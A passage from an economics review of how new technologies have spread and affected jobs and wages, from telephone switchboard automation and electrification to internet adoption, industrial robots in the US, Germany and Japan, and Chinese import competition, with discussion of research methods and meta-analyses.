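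Women who came of age later did much better. After a cutover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50% to 80%, but the share of young women with jobs did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or served food, often for lower pay. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work. They found no evidence that young women's wages fell, though wage data for the period are limited. This fits the model of Adão and colleagues, in which people who choose their skills after a technology arrives avoid most of the loss.

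The adjustment might have been harder if demand for office workers had not been growing throughout the United States, or if telephone operators had made up more than about 2% of working women. Lost jobs seem to have been harder to replace in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand. The findings apply mainly to white women, because AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Since the census was taken only once a decade, a woman who spent six years out of work before finding a job looks the same in the data as one who found a job the next day.

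### Why productivity gains can come late

Workers sometimes wait for gains because the technology has not yet produced many. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most trades. Steam's largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870.

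Telephone switching was slow to automate for a different reason. Inventors had a mechanical system by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not start adopting it until the late 1910s and did not finish until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that nearly everything else the company did had developed around its operators. AT&T had to adapt the business and the switches to each other, and even then the switches were profitable only in larger markets.

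The economist Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American power stations were selling electricity by the early 1880s, but at the end of the century electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved relatively little.

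The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and one broken shaft no longer stopped a whole floor. But these changes often required a new building, so owners whose old factories still made money had good reason to wait.

Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. David linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of electric motor capacity. That share is much less certain than the length of the delay, because factories were adopting assembly lines in the same period and electric motors made those lines easier to build.

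*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argues that official statistics can also understate productivity while firms are adopting a new technology. Suppose a firm with 100 workers and annual sales of $10 million buys a new technology, and for a year ten of its workers stop making goods to redesign the work and train the others. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. The ten workers have also produced a better way of working, which might be worth $1 million to the firm. National accounts would count a machine of that value as investment, but they mostly leave out reorganisation and training, so they record a fall in output when total output has not changed.

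The next year all 100 workers make goods again, and the new methods raise sales to $10.2 million. Measured output per worker rises by 13%, which overstates the improvement because some of those sales are the return on an asset that the accounts never recorded. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like a J. More generally, official figures understate productivity growth when spending on reorganisation grows faster than the stock of know-how it has built up, and overstate it when the stock grows faster.

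Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that counting the hidden assets that came with computer hardware and software would have put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. They infer the value of those assets from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and equipment, the difference may be know-how, but it may also reflect a lack of competitors or overoptimism.

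Shareholders can gain during the dip, but it is hard to know at the time whether output will ever rise, because reorganisations that eventually fail also lower measured productivity in their first years.

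## Tracking how technologies spread, from early inventions to the internet

American factories took about forty years to get much out of electric power, even though the United States had some of the earliest power stations. In most other places, people first had to wait for a new technology to arrive. Economists call this spread diffusion, and their studies measure access, use and income. A place has access to a technology once people there can get it, and use is how much they do with it. The income from it depends on who owns it, who works with it and whose work it replaces. For example, a village with mobile coverage has access, but its farmers may not own phones, and those who do may earn no more than before.

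### How late technologies reached other countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity and the internet. The adoption lag, or the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, averaged 45 years.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from how use grew afterwards. In their model, the curve of use rises steeply at first, because each new version of a technology adds a lot when there are few others, and then flattens. A country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. The American merchant fleet's curve was already quite flat early in the data, which implies that the United States adopted steamships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The same method gives 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959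 for Nigeria. These dates come from a 2008 draft of the paper, in which the average lag was 47 years. They are the best fit to each curve, and a country's first steamship may have arrived much earlier.

The method gave usable results for 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. It failed, for example, where records began too late or a civil war had disrupted the trend. Many of the missing cases are old technologies in poor countries, so the draft probably understates how long technologies took to reach those countries.

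The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has become much shorter. It fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The median country took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after it, so computers and post-war globalisation cannot have started it.

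Some countries caught up completely. In 1870 Japan's income per person was 42% of the average for the countries that now form the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Japan adopted steamships as late as Latin America, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies sooner than the OECD average, and by 1980 its income was 26% above that average. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan went through a similar change after 1950. The timing doesn't show whether faster adoption made these countries rich or whether something else, such as better schooling, caused both. In Comin and Hobijn's model, differences in adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries.

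### Why earlier access did not close the gap

Average income in Western countries (a group that here includes Japan) rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, even though new technologies were reaching poor countries sooner than before. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri (2017) attribute most of the widening gap to differences in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it.

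Suppose two countries with similar incomes get the telephone twenty years apart. If the later one eventually has as many lines per person as the earlier one, it experienced only a delay. If it levels off at a third as many, it also has a lasting gap in use.

Comin and Mestieri fitted trends to both gaps. The table shows what those trends imply for technologies invented in three different years.

| Year of invention | Adoption lag, Western countries | Adoption lag, other countries | Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones |
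|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

Non-Western countries' extra wait for access to new technologies shrank from 42 years to about three, while the gap in how much they used them grew. Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model, which reproduced about three-quarters of the actual widening in incomes between 1820 and 2000. Late adoption accounted for half of the widening in the nineteenth century, and the gap in use accounted for all of it in the twentieth. If the gap in use had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the ratio of Western to other incomes would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820.

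Poor countries might use less technology simply because they are poor. Comin and Mestieri try to remove this effect by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When they instead use estimates from American, British and French history, in which demand rises faster than income, technology still accounts for about two-thirds of the widening. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the use of a typical technology varies about five times as much between countries as income per person does.

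The intensity measure does not show why use is low. The cause could be a lack of roads for cars, a lack of credit to buy machines, or an interest group that blocks a competitor, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to separate these. A government that knew only its country's score could not tell whether to build roads or reform its banks.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies, including wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks. Countries took an average of 117 years to adopt mechanical spindles and two years to adopt 4G. Among technologies invented before 1990, the gap in use between rich and developing countries was again wider for later inventions. For mobile networks the gap seems to have closed, since developing economies reached 98% of the rich countries' level for 3G and 135% for 4G. But these figures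 measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone, so they are good evidence that access has spread but weak evidence about use.

### Following new technologies across the United States

National figures cannot show how long a technology takes to spread within a country. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) measured this for the United States by searching for technologies' names in patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors.

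They collected the two-word phrases in about three million patents by American inventors from 1976 to 2014. They removed phrases that were common before 1970 or appeared in too few highly cited patents. The remaining list included "fingerprint sensor", but also new problems and management terms such as "performance metrics". To remove these, they filtered the phrases by the sections in their Wikipedia articles. Articles on technologies tend to have sections on applications or types, while articles on problems tend to have sections on causes or symptoms. Research assistants who classified 700 of the articles by hand agreed with this filter 73% of the time.

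Kalyani and colleagues date a technology's emergence to the start of its first five-year run of rapid growth in patents. Their final list has 1,286 technologies, including the mobile phone (1985), the hybrid electric vehicle (1995) and the smartphone (2001). They define a technology's pioneer locations as the urban areas that together produced at least half of its patents in the ten years after it emerged. Digital imaging had four, including Rochester, New York, the home of Kodak.

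They then searched about 200 million online job advertisements, nearly all from 2010 to 2019, and found 51 million that mentioned at least one of the technologies. When they read a sample of 1,000, 91% of the mentions concerned something the worker would do, such as designing a product or entering data on a touch screen. Finally, they counted how often each technology came up in 321,373 earnings calls, in which managers of listed companies discuss results with investors. They describe the 276 technologies that came up in more than 100 calls as economically impactful. These 276 appear in 77% of the 51 million advertisements.

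Silicon Valley has 29% of the pioneer locations for the most impactful technologies, and the big cities between Boston and Washington have 28%. Together they have 56% (the two shares don't add up exactly because of rounding). A technology with three pioneer locations is counted three times, so these figures only roughly indicate each area's share of technologies.

Jobs that involve a technology start out concentrated too. If an urban area has 2% of all job advertisements and 6% of those that mention smartphones, its relative share is 3. Kalyani and colleagues calculate this share for 917 urban areas and measure concentration by how much it varies between them. If every area had a share of 1, concentration would be zero. On average, concentration falls by 18.5% in the first decade after a technology emerges, and at that pace it would reach zero after 54 years. A rougher method, which compares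 older technologies with newer ones, gives 82 years for the most impactful group of technologies.

Both figures come from extending a straight line well beyond the data, which cover few technologies more than 30 years old. A perfectly even spread is also a demanding standard that few kinds of work meet. At the same pace, technology jobs would take roughly 35 years, still most of a working life, to become about as evenly spread as college graduates.

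The education needed for these jobs falls slowly. In the year a technology emerges, 57.1% of the job advertisements that mention it are for graduate jobs, and thirty years later 50.2% are. By comparison, only about 30% of Americans had a degree in 2015. The job percentages are based on the share of graduates in each occupation, because few advertisements state whether a degree is required.

High-skill jobs are the slowest to spread from the places where a technology began. Pioneer locations start with far more than their share of a technology's jobs, and on current trends they would keep this advantage for 45 years in high-skill work and 31 years in low-skill work. The main reason seems to be that research, development and production stay near the pioneers, while jobs that only use the technology spread more than twice as fast. For example, engineers still design smartphones mostly in Silicon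 Valley, but people sell and repair them everywhere. The jobs were classified as developing or using a technology by keywords, and a hand check found the classification right only about two-thirds of the time. If the errors are random, the real difference in speed is probably larger.

Technology jobs spread beyond the pioneer locations where a technology was first developed, but the first jobs to arrive elsewhere tend to need less education and pay less. A graduate who wants to develop a new technology may have to move to a pioneer location even decades after it emerged.

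Kalyani and colleagues give three caveats. Advertisements show which jobs employers wanted to fill, some of which may have stayed empty. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once it is ordinary, as they have with electricity, which is why the study leaves out older inventions. The most serious limitation is that advertisements show jobs that appear with a technology but not those that disappear because of it. If a supermarket replaces eight cashiers with touch-screen tills and advertises for two people to look after them, the data record only the two new technology jobs, so a region could seem to be catching up while it was losing work.

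### Where computers replaced office work

In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), David Autor and David Dorn compared commuting zones from 1980 to 2005. Employers adopted computers faster in zones that started with more routine work, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Less-educated workers there moved out of routine jobs and into services such as cleaning and food preparation, while well-educated workers moved in from elsewhere. Earnings grew most at the top and the bottom, a pattern called polarisation. A zone's average wage may not show this, because the average can rise even if former bookkeepers earn less.

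Housing costs also affect where computers replace people. *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (Smith, 2026) describes a study by Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro of information technology (IT) spending at over 200,000 American workplaces. Firms in expensive cities spent more on IT per worker, and those cities lost routine office jobs, such as bookkeeping and data entry, faster than cheaper cities did. In 1990 expensive cities had a larger share of such jobs than other cities, but by 2015 they had a smaller share.

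A computer costs about the same everywhere, but a bookkeeper has to earn more in New York to cover the rent. Suppose a bookkeeper costs an employer $70,000 a year there and $50,000 in a cheaper city, and software can do the job for $60,000. Only the New York firm saves money by switching. If the price of the software later falls to $45,000, the other firm will switch too. Job losses from automation can therefore also reach some regions later than others, and a cheap city that has kept its office jobs may still lose them as software prices fall.

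The study estimates that when IT becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 2.5% more of it per routine office worker, but only 0.87% more per worker in jobs such as science and engineering. Computers therefore tend to replace routine office workers but make scientists and engineers more useful. In the study's model, the 65% fall in IT prices after 1990 explains only about 30% of the difference in routine office job losses between expensive and cheap cities.

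### Where the internet raised wages

In the 1990s many people expected the internet to help remote places most, because it gave them cheap access to distant customers and suppliers. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, tested this with data on American counties from 1995 to 2000, when businesses first went online in large numbers. They found substantial wage gains from advanced internet technology only in the 6% of counties that were already rich, populous and well educated and had many firms in industries that relied on IT.

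"Advanced" means that a workplace used the internet for at least two demanding purposes, such as purchasing or customer service. Such uses often required firms to reorganise work and hire skilled staff. A working-paper version reports that wages grew by 28.6% in the 163 favoured counties and by 20.5% in the others. Advanced internet investment accounted for 6.5 percentage points of the growth in the favoured group and only 0.2 points elsewhere.

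By 2000 basic internet use, such as email and web browsing, was common almost everywhere, and it had no detectable link with local wages. Forman and colleagues suggest that it was too widespread for a comparison between counties to reveal its benefits. Email could therefore have been useful to a firm in rural Kansas without producing a visible difference in local pay.

The favoured counties might have pulled ahead for reasons other than the internet. Forman and colleagues checked earlier years and found that wage growth became strongly linked to later internet investment only in 1996, just after the commercial internet took off. They also isolated differences in investment that came from local telecommunications costs and similar factors. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but they can't fully rule out the effect of the technology boom, which raised pay in many of the same places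 during the same years. The data also cover only average wages, so we can't tell whether a cleaner in a favoured county gained anything.

Over a longer period, large firms seem to be the main link between IT and city wages. Eckert, Ganapati and Walsh (2022) find in *Urban-Biased Growth* that American wage growth since 1980 has been concentrated in densely populated places, and that large firms that use a lot of IT in business services, such as consulting, account for all of this pattern. The relationship between a city's density and its wages nearly doubled in strength. If a city twice as dense as another paid 4% more in 1980, for instance, it would now pay almost 8% more.

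Their explanation is that cheaper IT helps large firms most. A program that cuts costs by 1% saves $10 million a year for a firm with annual costs of $1 billion, but only $10,000 for one with annual costs of $1 million. Large business-services firms are mostly in dense cities, so the gains appeared there. In their model, falling IT prices account for about 75% of the increase in the link between density and wages.

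### Why poorer regions stopped catching up

For a century before 1980, incomes grew faster in poorer American states than in richer ones, and the gap closed by about 1.8% a year, according to Ganong and Shoag. Between 1990 and 2010, it closed at less than half that rate. The slowdown raised the expected time for a poor state to close half of the gap from about 39 years to more than 75.

Ganong and Shoag blame housing limits that keep less-skilled workers out of rich places, but evidence on IT suggests those places also pulled ahead because computers raised pay most where it was already high. Both explanations can be right, and the two effects reinforce each other. Cheaper IT raises what a large firm in New York can pay consultants, who then bid up rents. Higher rents give employers more reason to replace clerks with software. A clerk in a poor state considering a move to New York therefore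 faces higher rent and fewer clerical jobs.

The internet cannot have started the slowdown in convergence between rich and poor places, because few businesses used it before 1995. Computers came early enough, but it is hard to say how much of the slowdown they caused. The 75% that Eckert and colleagues attribute to IT concerns the pay gap between densely and thinly populated places, which is not the same as the gap between rich and poor ones. Dense places are often rich, but so are some thinly populated ones.

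Studies of local pay also don't measure what people gained as customers. Online shopping may have brought those gains to remote counties quickly, even though the best-paid work stayed in the cities.

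## Comparing regions with more and fewer industrial robots

Industrial robots are easier to study than computers or the internet, because they do a few well-defined jobs and most are used in a handful of industries. Car makers had 38% of them and electronics firms another 15%, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe roughly quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. Regions with car plants got many more of these robots than regions with paper mills, so economists can compare what happened to jobs and pay in each.

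### Robots in American commuting zones

Acemoglu and Restrepo's exposure measure uses European robot figures from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, largely because their populations were ageing faster and they were short of middle-aged factory workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might not match America's.

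The European figures are useful only if American firms adopted robots in the same industries, and on the whole they did. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the European figures to predict how many robots each American zone had gained, then compared the predictions with changes in employment and wages from 1990 to 2007. US robot counts by industry start only in 2004, so they had to extrapolate from three years of data to the whole period. A second method of estimating the missing years gave almost the same results.

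Exposed zones might have lost jobs for reasons other than robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for differences in age, education, race and industry, for Chinese imports, and for the share of routine jobs. They also found that between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages in the zones that later got the most robots had followed much the same path as elsewhere. The later losses were therefore not the continuation of a long decline, though a separate shock could have hit the same industries after 1990.

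One more robot per thousand workers in a commuting zone lowered the share of people with private-sector jobs by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with other commuting zones. The fall in employment equals about six jobs lost per robot. Pittsburgh gained roughly one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, and Detroit about nine more than West Palm Beach.

Only about a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the others were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Men lost more jobs than women, mostly in factories, while women's losses were mostly elsewhere. Even people with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain.

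Few people seem to have moved away from the exposed zones. Population loss accounts for about a quarter of the fall in employment, though that estimate is imprecise. About three-quarters of the additional people without work had stopped looking for it, and more people claimed retirement and disability benefits. House prices and rents fell. Wage income also fell, but income from other sources did not noticeably change, which suggests that many of the people who profited from the robots lived elsewhere.

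When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the period to 2014, the employment loss per robot is smaller, at 0.25 points, but the wage loss is larger, at 1.1%. They suggest that falling wages may have brought some of the jobs back, which would mean that employment in these regions was recovering after two decades but wages were not. The later figures also include the Great Recession, which they deliberately exclude from their main results.

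### What a regional comparison cannot show

Comparing regions misses the effects they all share, such as cheaper cars, and these effects can determine whether the country as a whole gains or loses. The table shows three imaginary countries, each with two regions of equal population. The figures are changes in jobs per thousand adults after robots arrive in one region.

| Country | Region with robots | Region without robots | Difference between regions | Whole country |
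|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −4 | +1 |
| C | −6 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

In country B, lower prices and higher dividends create jobs everywhere, so the country gains. In country C, laid-off workers buy less from the other region, which hurts that region too. A researcher who compared the two regions would get the same answer in all three countries, and more data of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

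Comparing regions misses what the rest of the country gains from cheaper goods and higher capital income, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use their economic model to estimate those gains. They assume, among other things, that a robot cuts the cost of a task by about 30% and does the work of three people. They estimate that, with these gains included, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. That is a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in total by 2007.

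These national figures are less certain than the local ones, as Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge. Reasonable changes to the model's numbers make little difference to the result, but they don't test the model's structure. In the model, for example, competition makes firms pass cost savings on to customers. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider 2025) reviews the evidence on whether this happens. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels found that robots lowered prices across 17 industrialised countries. When Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated the analysis using only manufacturing and mining, where robots are common, the effect on prices was no longer statistically significant. Stiebale and colleagues found that robots increased profit margins only at firms that were already highly profitable. If firms kept much of the saving, the gain that is shared with customers in the model went mostly to the firms'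 owners.

### German factories kept their workers

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but its regions with more robots did not lose jobs overall. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German counties from 1994 to 2014. For each additional robot, a county had about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2 more jobs in other sectors.

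Nearly all the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. Some of them may have been existing jobs that manufacturers outsourced. German firms were outsourcing more work in this period, and Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged it. If a car maker stops employing cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the county's statistics show a loss of manufacturing jobs and a gain in service jobs, even if the same people do the same work.

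The data come from social security records, which follow individual workers from job to job. People who already worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant twenty years later if their region had more robots. About three-quarters of this effect came from workers who had changed occupation within the plant, typically to one that was less routine and better paid. Workers who left their plant had more trouble finding another manufacturing job.

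Dauth and colleagues also followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994. They compared workers in an industry with many new robots (at the 75th percentile) with workers in an industry with few (at the 25th). Over twenty years, the workers in the industry with many new robots spent 171 more days at their original plant. Their total earnings were lower by about 9% of one year's pay, too little to distinguish from no effect. Among machine operators, the difference was about 41% of a year's pay.

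Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed at their plants benefited from both longer employment and higher wages. The evidence for longer employment is stronger, because the extra earnings at the original plant, about 43% of a year's pay, are roughly what a worker would earn in 171 days without a raise.

Most of the adjustment fell on young people. Those who entered the labour market after 1994 account for just over half of the missing manufacturing jobs, because factories hired fewer of them. They also took most of the additional service jobs, and gained more jobs in services than they missed in factories. In regions with more robots, more young workers had university degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think that young people may even have benefited in the long run. But the young people who went to university may not have been the ones who would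 otherwise have worked in a factory.

Young Germans went into other work, much as young American women did after telephone companies automated their switchboards. But many American operators lost their jobs, while German factories gave their existing workers other tasks.

Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025) found in *Training or Retiring?* that robots led more German manufacturing workers to retire early. A summary by the research group behind the paper adds that these workers tended to retire without first becoming unemployed. This is compatible with the finding that workers stayed at their plants for longer, since nobody in the sample for that finding was over 44 in 1994. The public pension system therefore bore part of the cost of automation, and that part would not appear in layoff counts or the unemployment rate.

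Robots also led more people to get training, mainly in local services rather than in the factories that installed the robots. This fits the growth in business services and suggests that the factory workers who changed occupation learned their new work mostly on the job.

### Japan, and why countries differ

Robots seem to have increased employment in Japan. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) uses robot prices from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots became much cheaper, while assembly robots fell less in price. Vehicle makers mostly used welding robots and electronics makers mostly used assembly robots, so the cost of automating fell faster for vehicle makers.

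Adachi and his colleagues found that when robots became 1% cheaper for an industry, it used about 1.5% more of them and employed 0.44% more people. Lower costs had let these industries expand enough to more than replace the jobs lost to robots. Across Japanese regions, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%, while they put the comparable American figure at a 1.6% fall. Almost all the Japanese gain was in manufacturing.

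Robot prices could mislead if strong demand from a growing industry moved them, but the results were similar when Adachi and colleagues used export prices or left out the largest buyers, car and electrical machinery makers. The choice of method doesn't seem to explain why Japan differs from the United States. An earlier study by Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) followed Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach and found no clear link between robots and total employment in Japanese regions, but a positive link in manufacturing.

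Labour institutions may explain part of the difference between countries. Dauth and colleagues divided German regions into two halves by union membership rate. Robots increased the number of workers who stayed at their plant by twice as much in the more unionised half as in the less unionised half, and manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs per robot. Unions can make layoffs expensive, and German works councils, which represent employees inside a firm, can negotiate alternatives. But the estimates for the two halves are imprecise, and the regions may differ in other ways.

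Keeping factory workers employed could also have protected other local jobs. In American regions, shops and builders lost business when factory workers lost income. Dauth and colleagues note that robots did not cause mass layoffs in Germany, so workers there lost less of the income that supports other local businesses.

The effect on jobs also depends on which industry installs the robots. The growth in German services came from regions where car makers installed them. Robots in other industries displaced factory workers at a similar rate but did not bring comparable service jobs. Germany exports many cars, and a firm that sells to the whole world can expand more when its costs fall than one that already supplies most of a small market. Japan's manufacturers also expanded their output. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the Japanese team notes that Japan was also unusual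 in adopting robots very early and making them at home.

None of these studies tests the explanations against each other. The United States also has a car industry, but its exposed regions lost jobs, so having car plants isn't enough to prevent that. A comparison of only three countries can't show how much American regions would have gained from unions like Germany's or robot makers like Japan's.

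### Firms that adopt robots usually grow

Studies of individual firms are more encouraging than most regional ones. For *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023) added questions about robots to a large survey of German workplaces and linked the answers to social security records. They followed manufacturing plants before and after each bought its first robot. Employment rose afterwards, especially among engineers, technicians and managers. The number of workers in routine manual jobs did not fall, but turnover among them increased.

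These plants also hired more young workers, which seems to contradict Dauth and colleagues. Deng and colleagues suggest that the firms hiring fewer young people were competitors without robots. Suppose a plant buys robots, cuts its prices and hires 20 more young workers, while three competitors in the same region lose orders and hire 30 fewer between them. A regional study would find that 10 fewer young workers were hired, even though a study of the first plant alone would find that robots create jobs for young people.

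Deng and colleagues report that studies in Spain and Denmark also found that firms with robots grew. Results for France conflict. One study found that employment fell after firms adopted robots, and that firms more prone to adopt them lost more jobs than others. Another found that firms with robots grew, but argued that they did so at the expense of firms without them. A firm's growth is therefore weak evidence about the country, or even about the firm's own town.

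### Are there enough industries to compare?

Shift-share studies contain less independent evidence than they appear to. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 722 commuting zones, but they calculate each zone's exposure to robots from only 19 industries. If something other than robots hurts car making, it hurts every car town at once. Fifty car towns therefore provide little more evidence than one, but standard statistical methods may count them as fifty separate cases and make the result look too certain.

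Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales described this problem in 2019 and proposed a correction that treats regions with similar industries as related. When Dauth and colleagues apply it, their main results weaken. Researchers usually consider an estimate statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. By the conventional method, the German loss of manufacturing jobs is 2.9 times its standard error and the gain in other sectors is 2.2 times. With the correction, both are 1.6 times.

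The finding that German regions did not lose jobs overall is more secure. Even with the correction, the German data make it very unlikely that total employment fell as much per robot as it did in the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo applied a similar correction, developed by Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel, and it made no systematic difference. They think this is because they had already accounted for the other large shocks to American industries.

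A more basic objection is that the industries that adopted robots may have been in trouble for other reasons. Using European data doesn't solve this if the same trouble affected Europe too. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that the industries with the most robots were increasing their output, which would be odd if demand for their products was collapsing. They also find no similar job losses from other machinery or IT, so the results do not simply reflect investment in general.

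The results still depend somewhat on which industries serve as the comparison. Textiles, paper and printing had few robots but were shrinking anyway. Without an adjustment for that decline, the estimated effect of robots on employment is about 30% smaller. Car making could also be driving the results, since seven of the ten most exposed zones are in Michigan. But Acemoglu and Restrepo still find job losses when they exclude those ten zones, and their separate analysis of other industries indicates that car making is not the explanation.

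All these studies also assume that an industry adopts robots at the same rate everywhere. If a car maker installs robots in a new plant in Tennessee and leaves an old one in Michigan unchanged, the calculation still assigns robots to both. Surveys of actual robot use, like the one in Germany, avoid this problem but don't easily measure effects outside the firm.

### What many studies find on average

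Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that robots have small effects on wages and employment on average. *Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) collected 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect on wages that was close to zero and not statistically significant. *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about employment from 644 estimates in 33 studies, but it found harmful effects in some settings, including the United States, manufacturing and middle-skilled occupations.

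Both teams also looked for selective reporting, which happens when researchers or journals prefer results that point in one direction. Meta-analysts often check for it by seeing whether imprecise estimates scatter evenly around the precise ones. If most fall on one side, some on the other side have probably gone unpublished. *Robots and wages* finds little selective reporting overall, but a preference for negative results in research on the United States. Guarascio and colleagues also find a preference for negative wage results.

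American wage losses from robots are therefore probably smaller than the published studies, taken together, imply. Any one study could still be right, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates remain negative across many checks. But it is safer to treat their figure of 0.77% as one estimate among many than as the established effect of a robot on wages.

An average near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. If one country loses 1.6% of its jobs and another gains 2.2%, the average is a small gain that neither country experienced. Many of the underlying estimates also compare regions or firms, so they leave out effects common to all of them, and averaging more such estimates does not fix the omission. The meta-analyses are good evidence that robots do not reduce wages and employment everywhere, but they provide little evidence about what happened in a particular place such as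 Detroit.

The productivity gains also seem to be small. Schneider analysed 1,849 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had so far raised productivity only slightly at best. Selective reporting here favoured positive results instead. Schneider works for VDMA, a trade association of German machinery makers, which would presumably have preferred a larger estimated effect.

Small productivity gains make it harder for other jobs to replace those lost to robots, and leave less for the rest of the country to share. Schneider finds signs of diminishing returns, perhaps because firms automated the easiest tasks first. Some gains may also still be to come, since factories often have to reorganise before robots raise productivity. Schneider cites a Chinese study in which productivity first fell as firms added robots and later rose, much like the J-curve that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues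 describe for computers.

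## Following places and workers after Chinese import competition

Studies of American robots compare regions, so they can't show whether the original workers share in a region's recovery. Economists know more about this in the case of Chinese imports, because they have followed both places and individual workers for almost twenty years. Chinese products made up 0.6% of American spending on goods in 1991 and 4.6% in 2007, and the share grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

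In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They measured exposure as the growth in Chinese imports per worker, calculated from each zone's mix of industries. A zone that made furniture or clothes was much more exposed than one that made paper. They used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to separate import growth that began in China from growth caused by rising American demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo later used data on European robot adoption for a similar reason.

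Between 2000 and 2007, a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure lost 4.5% more of its manufacturing jobs than a zone at the 25th. Its employment rate fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and its average weekly earnings by 0.8% more. The zones that later faced the most Chinese competition did not lose factory jobs faster than others between 1970 and 1990, so their later losses don't seem to continue an earlier decline.

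Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition removed about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs nationwide between 1990 and 2007, about a fifth of the fall in manufacturing employment relative to the working-age population. The estimate includes only the import growth they attribute to changes in China, and including all import growth from China would roughly double the share. It also assumes that factory jobs lost in exposed zones did not reappear elsewhere, which is plausible because China bought far less from the United States than it sold there.

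In *The China shock*, a later review of the evidence, the same three economists reported that wages and labour-force participation stayed low in exposed places for at least a decade, and that the expected job gains in other industries had not yet appeared.

### Splitting a change in jobs into flows of people

Those job gains did arrive after 2010, according to Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) in *Places versus People*. They used unemployment insurance records that link employers and employees in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. Each worker has a permanent code, so researchers can see when someone changes employer, industry or commuting zone. Census and tax records add details such as age, education and country of birth.

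Job counts show little about what happens to individual workers. Suppose a town's factories employ 1,000 people in 2000 and 800 in 2019. The net loss of 200 could mean that 300 workers retired, 250 left for other jobs and 350 joined. It could also mean that the factories laid off 200 people and nobody else came or went.

Autor and colleagues therefore split each zone's change in jobs into four kinds of movement: people starting or stopping work, switching between manufacturing and other sectors, moving between zones, and passing the age of 18 or 65. For each kind, they compared more exposed zones with less exposed ones. The four effects add up to the effect on total employment.

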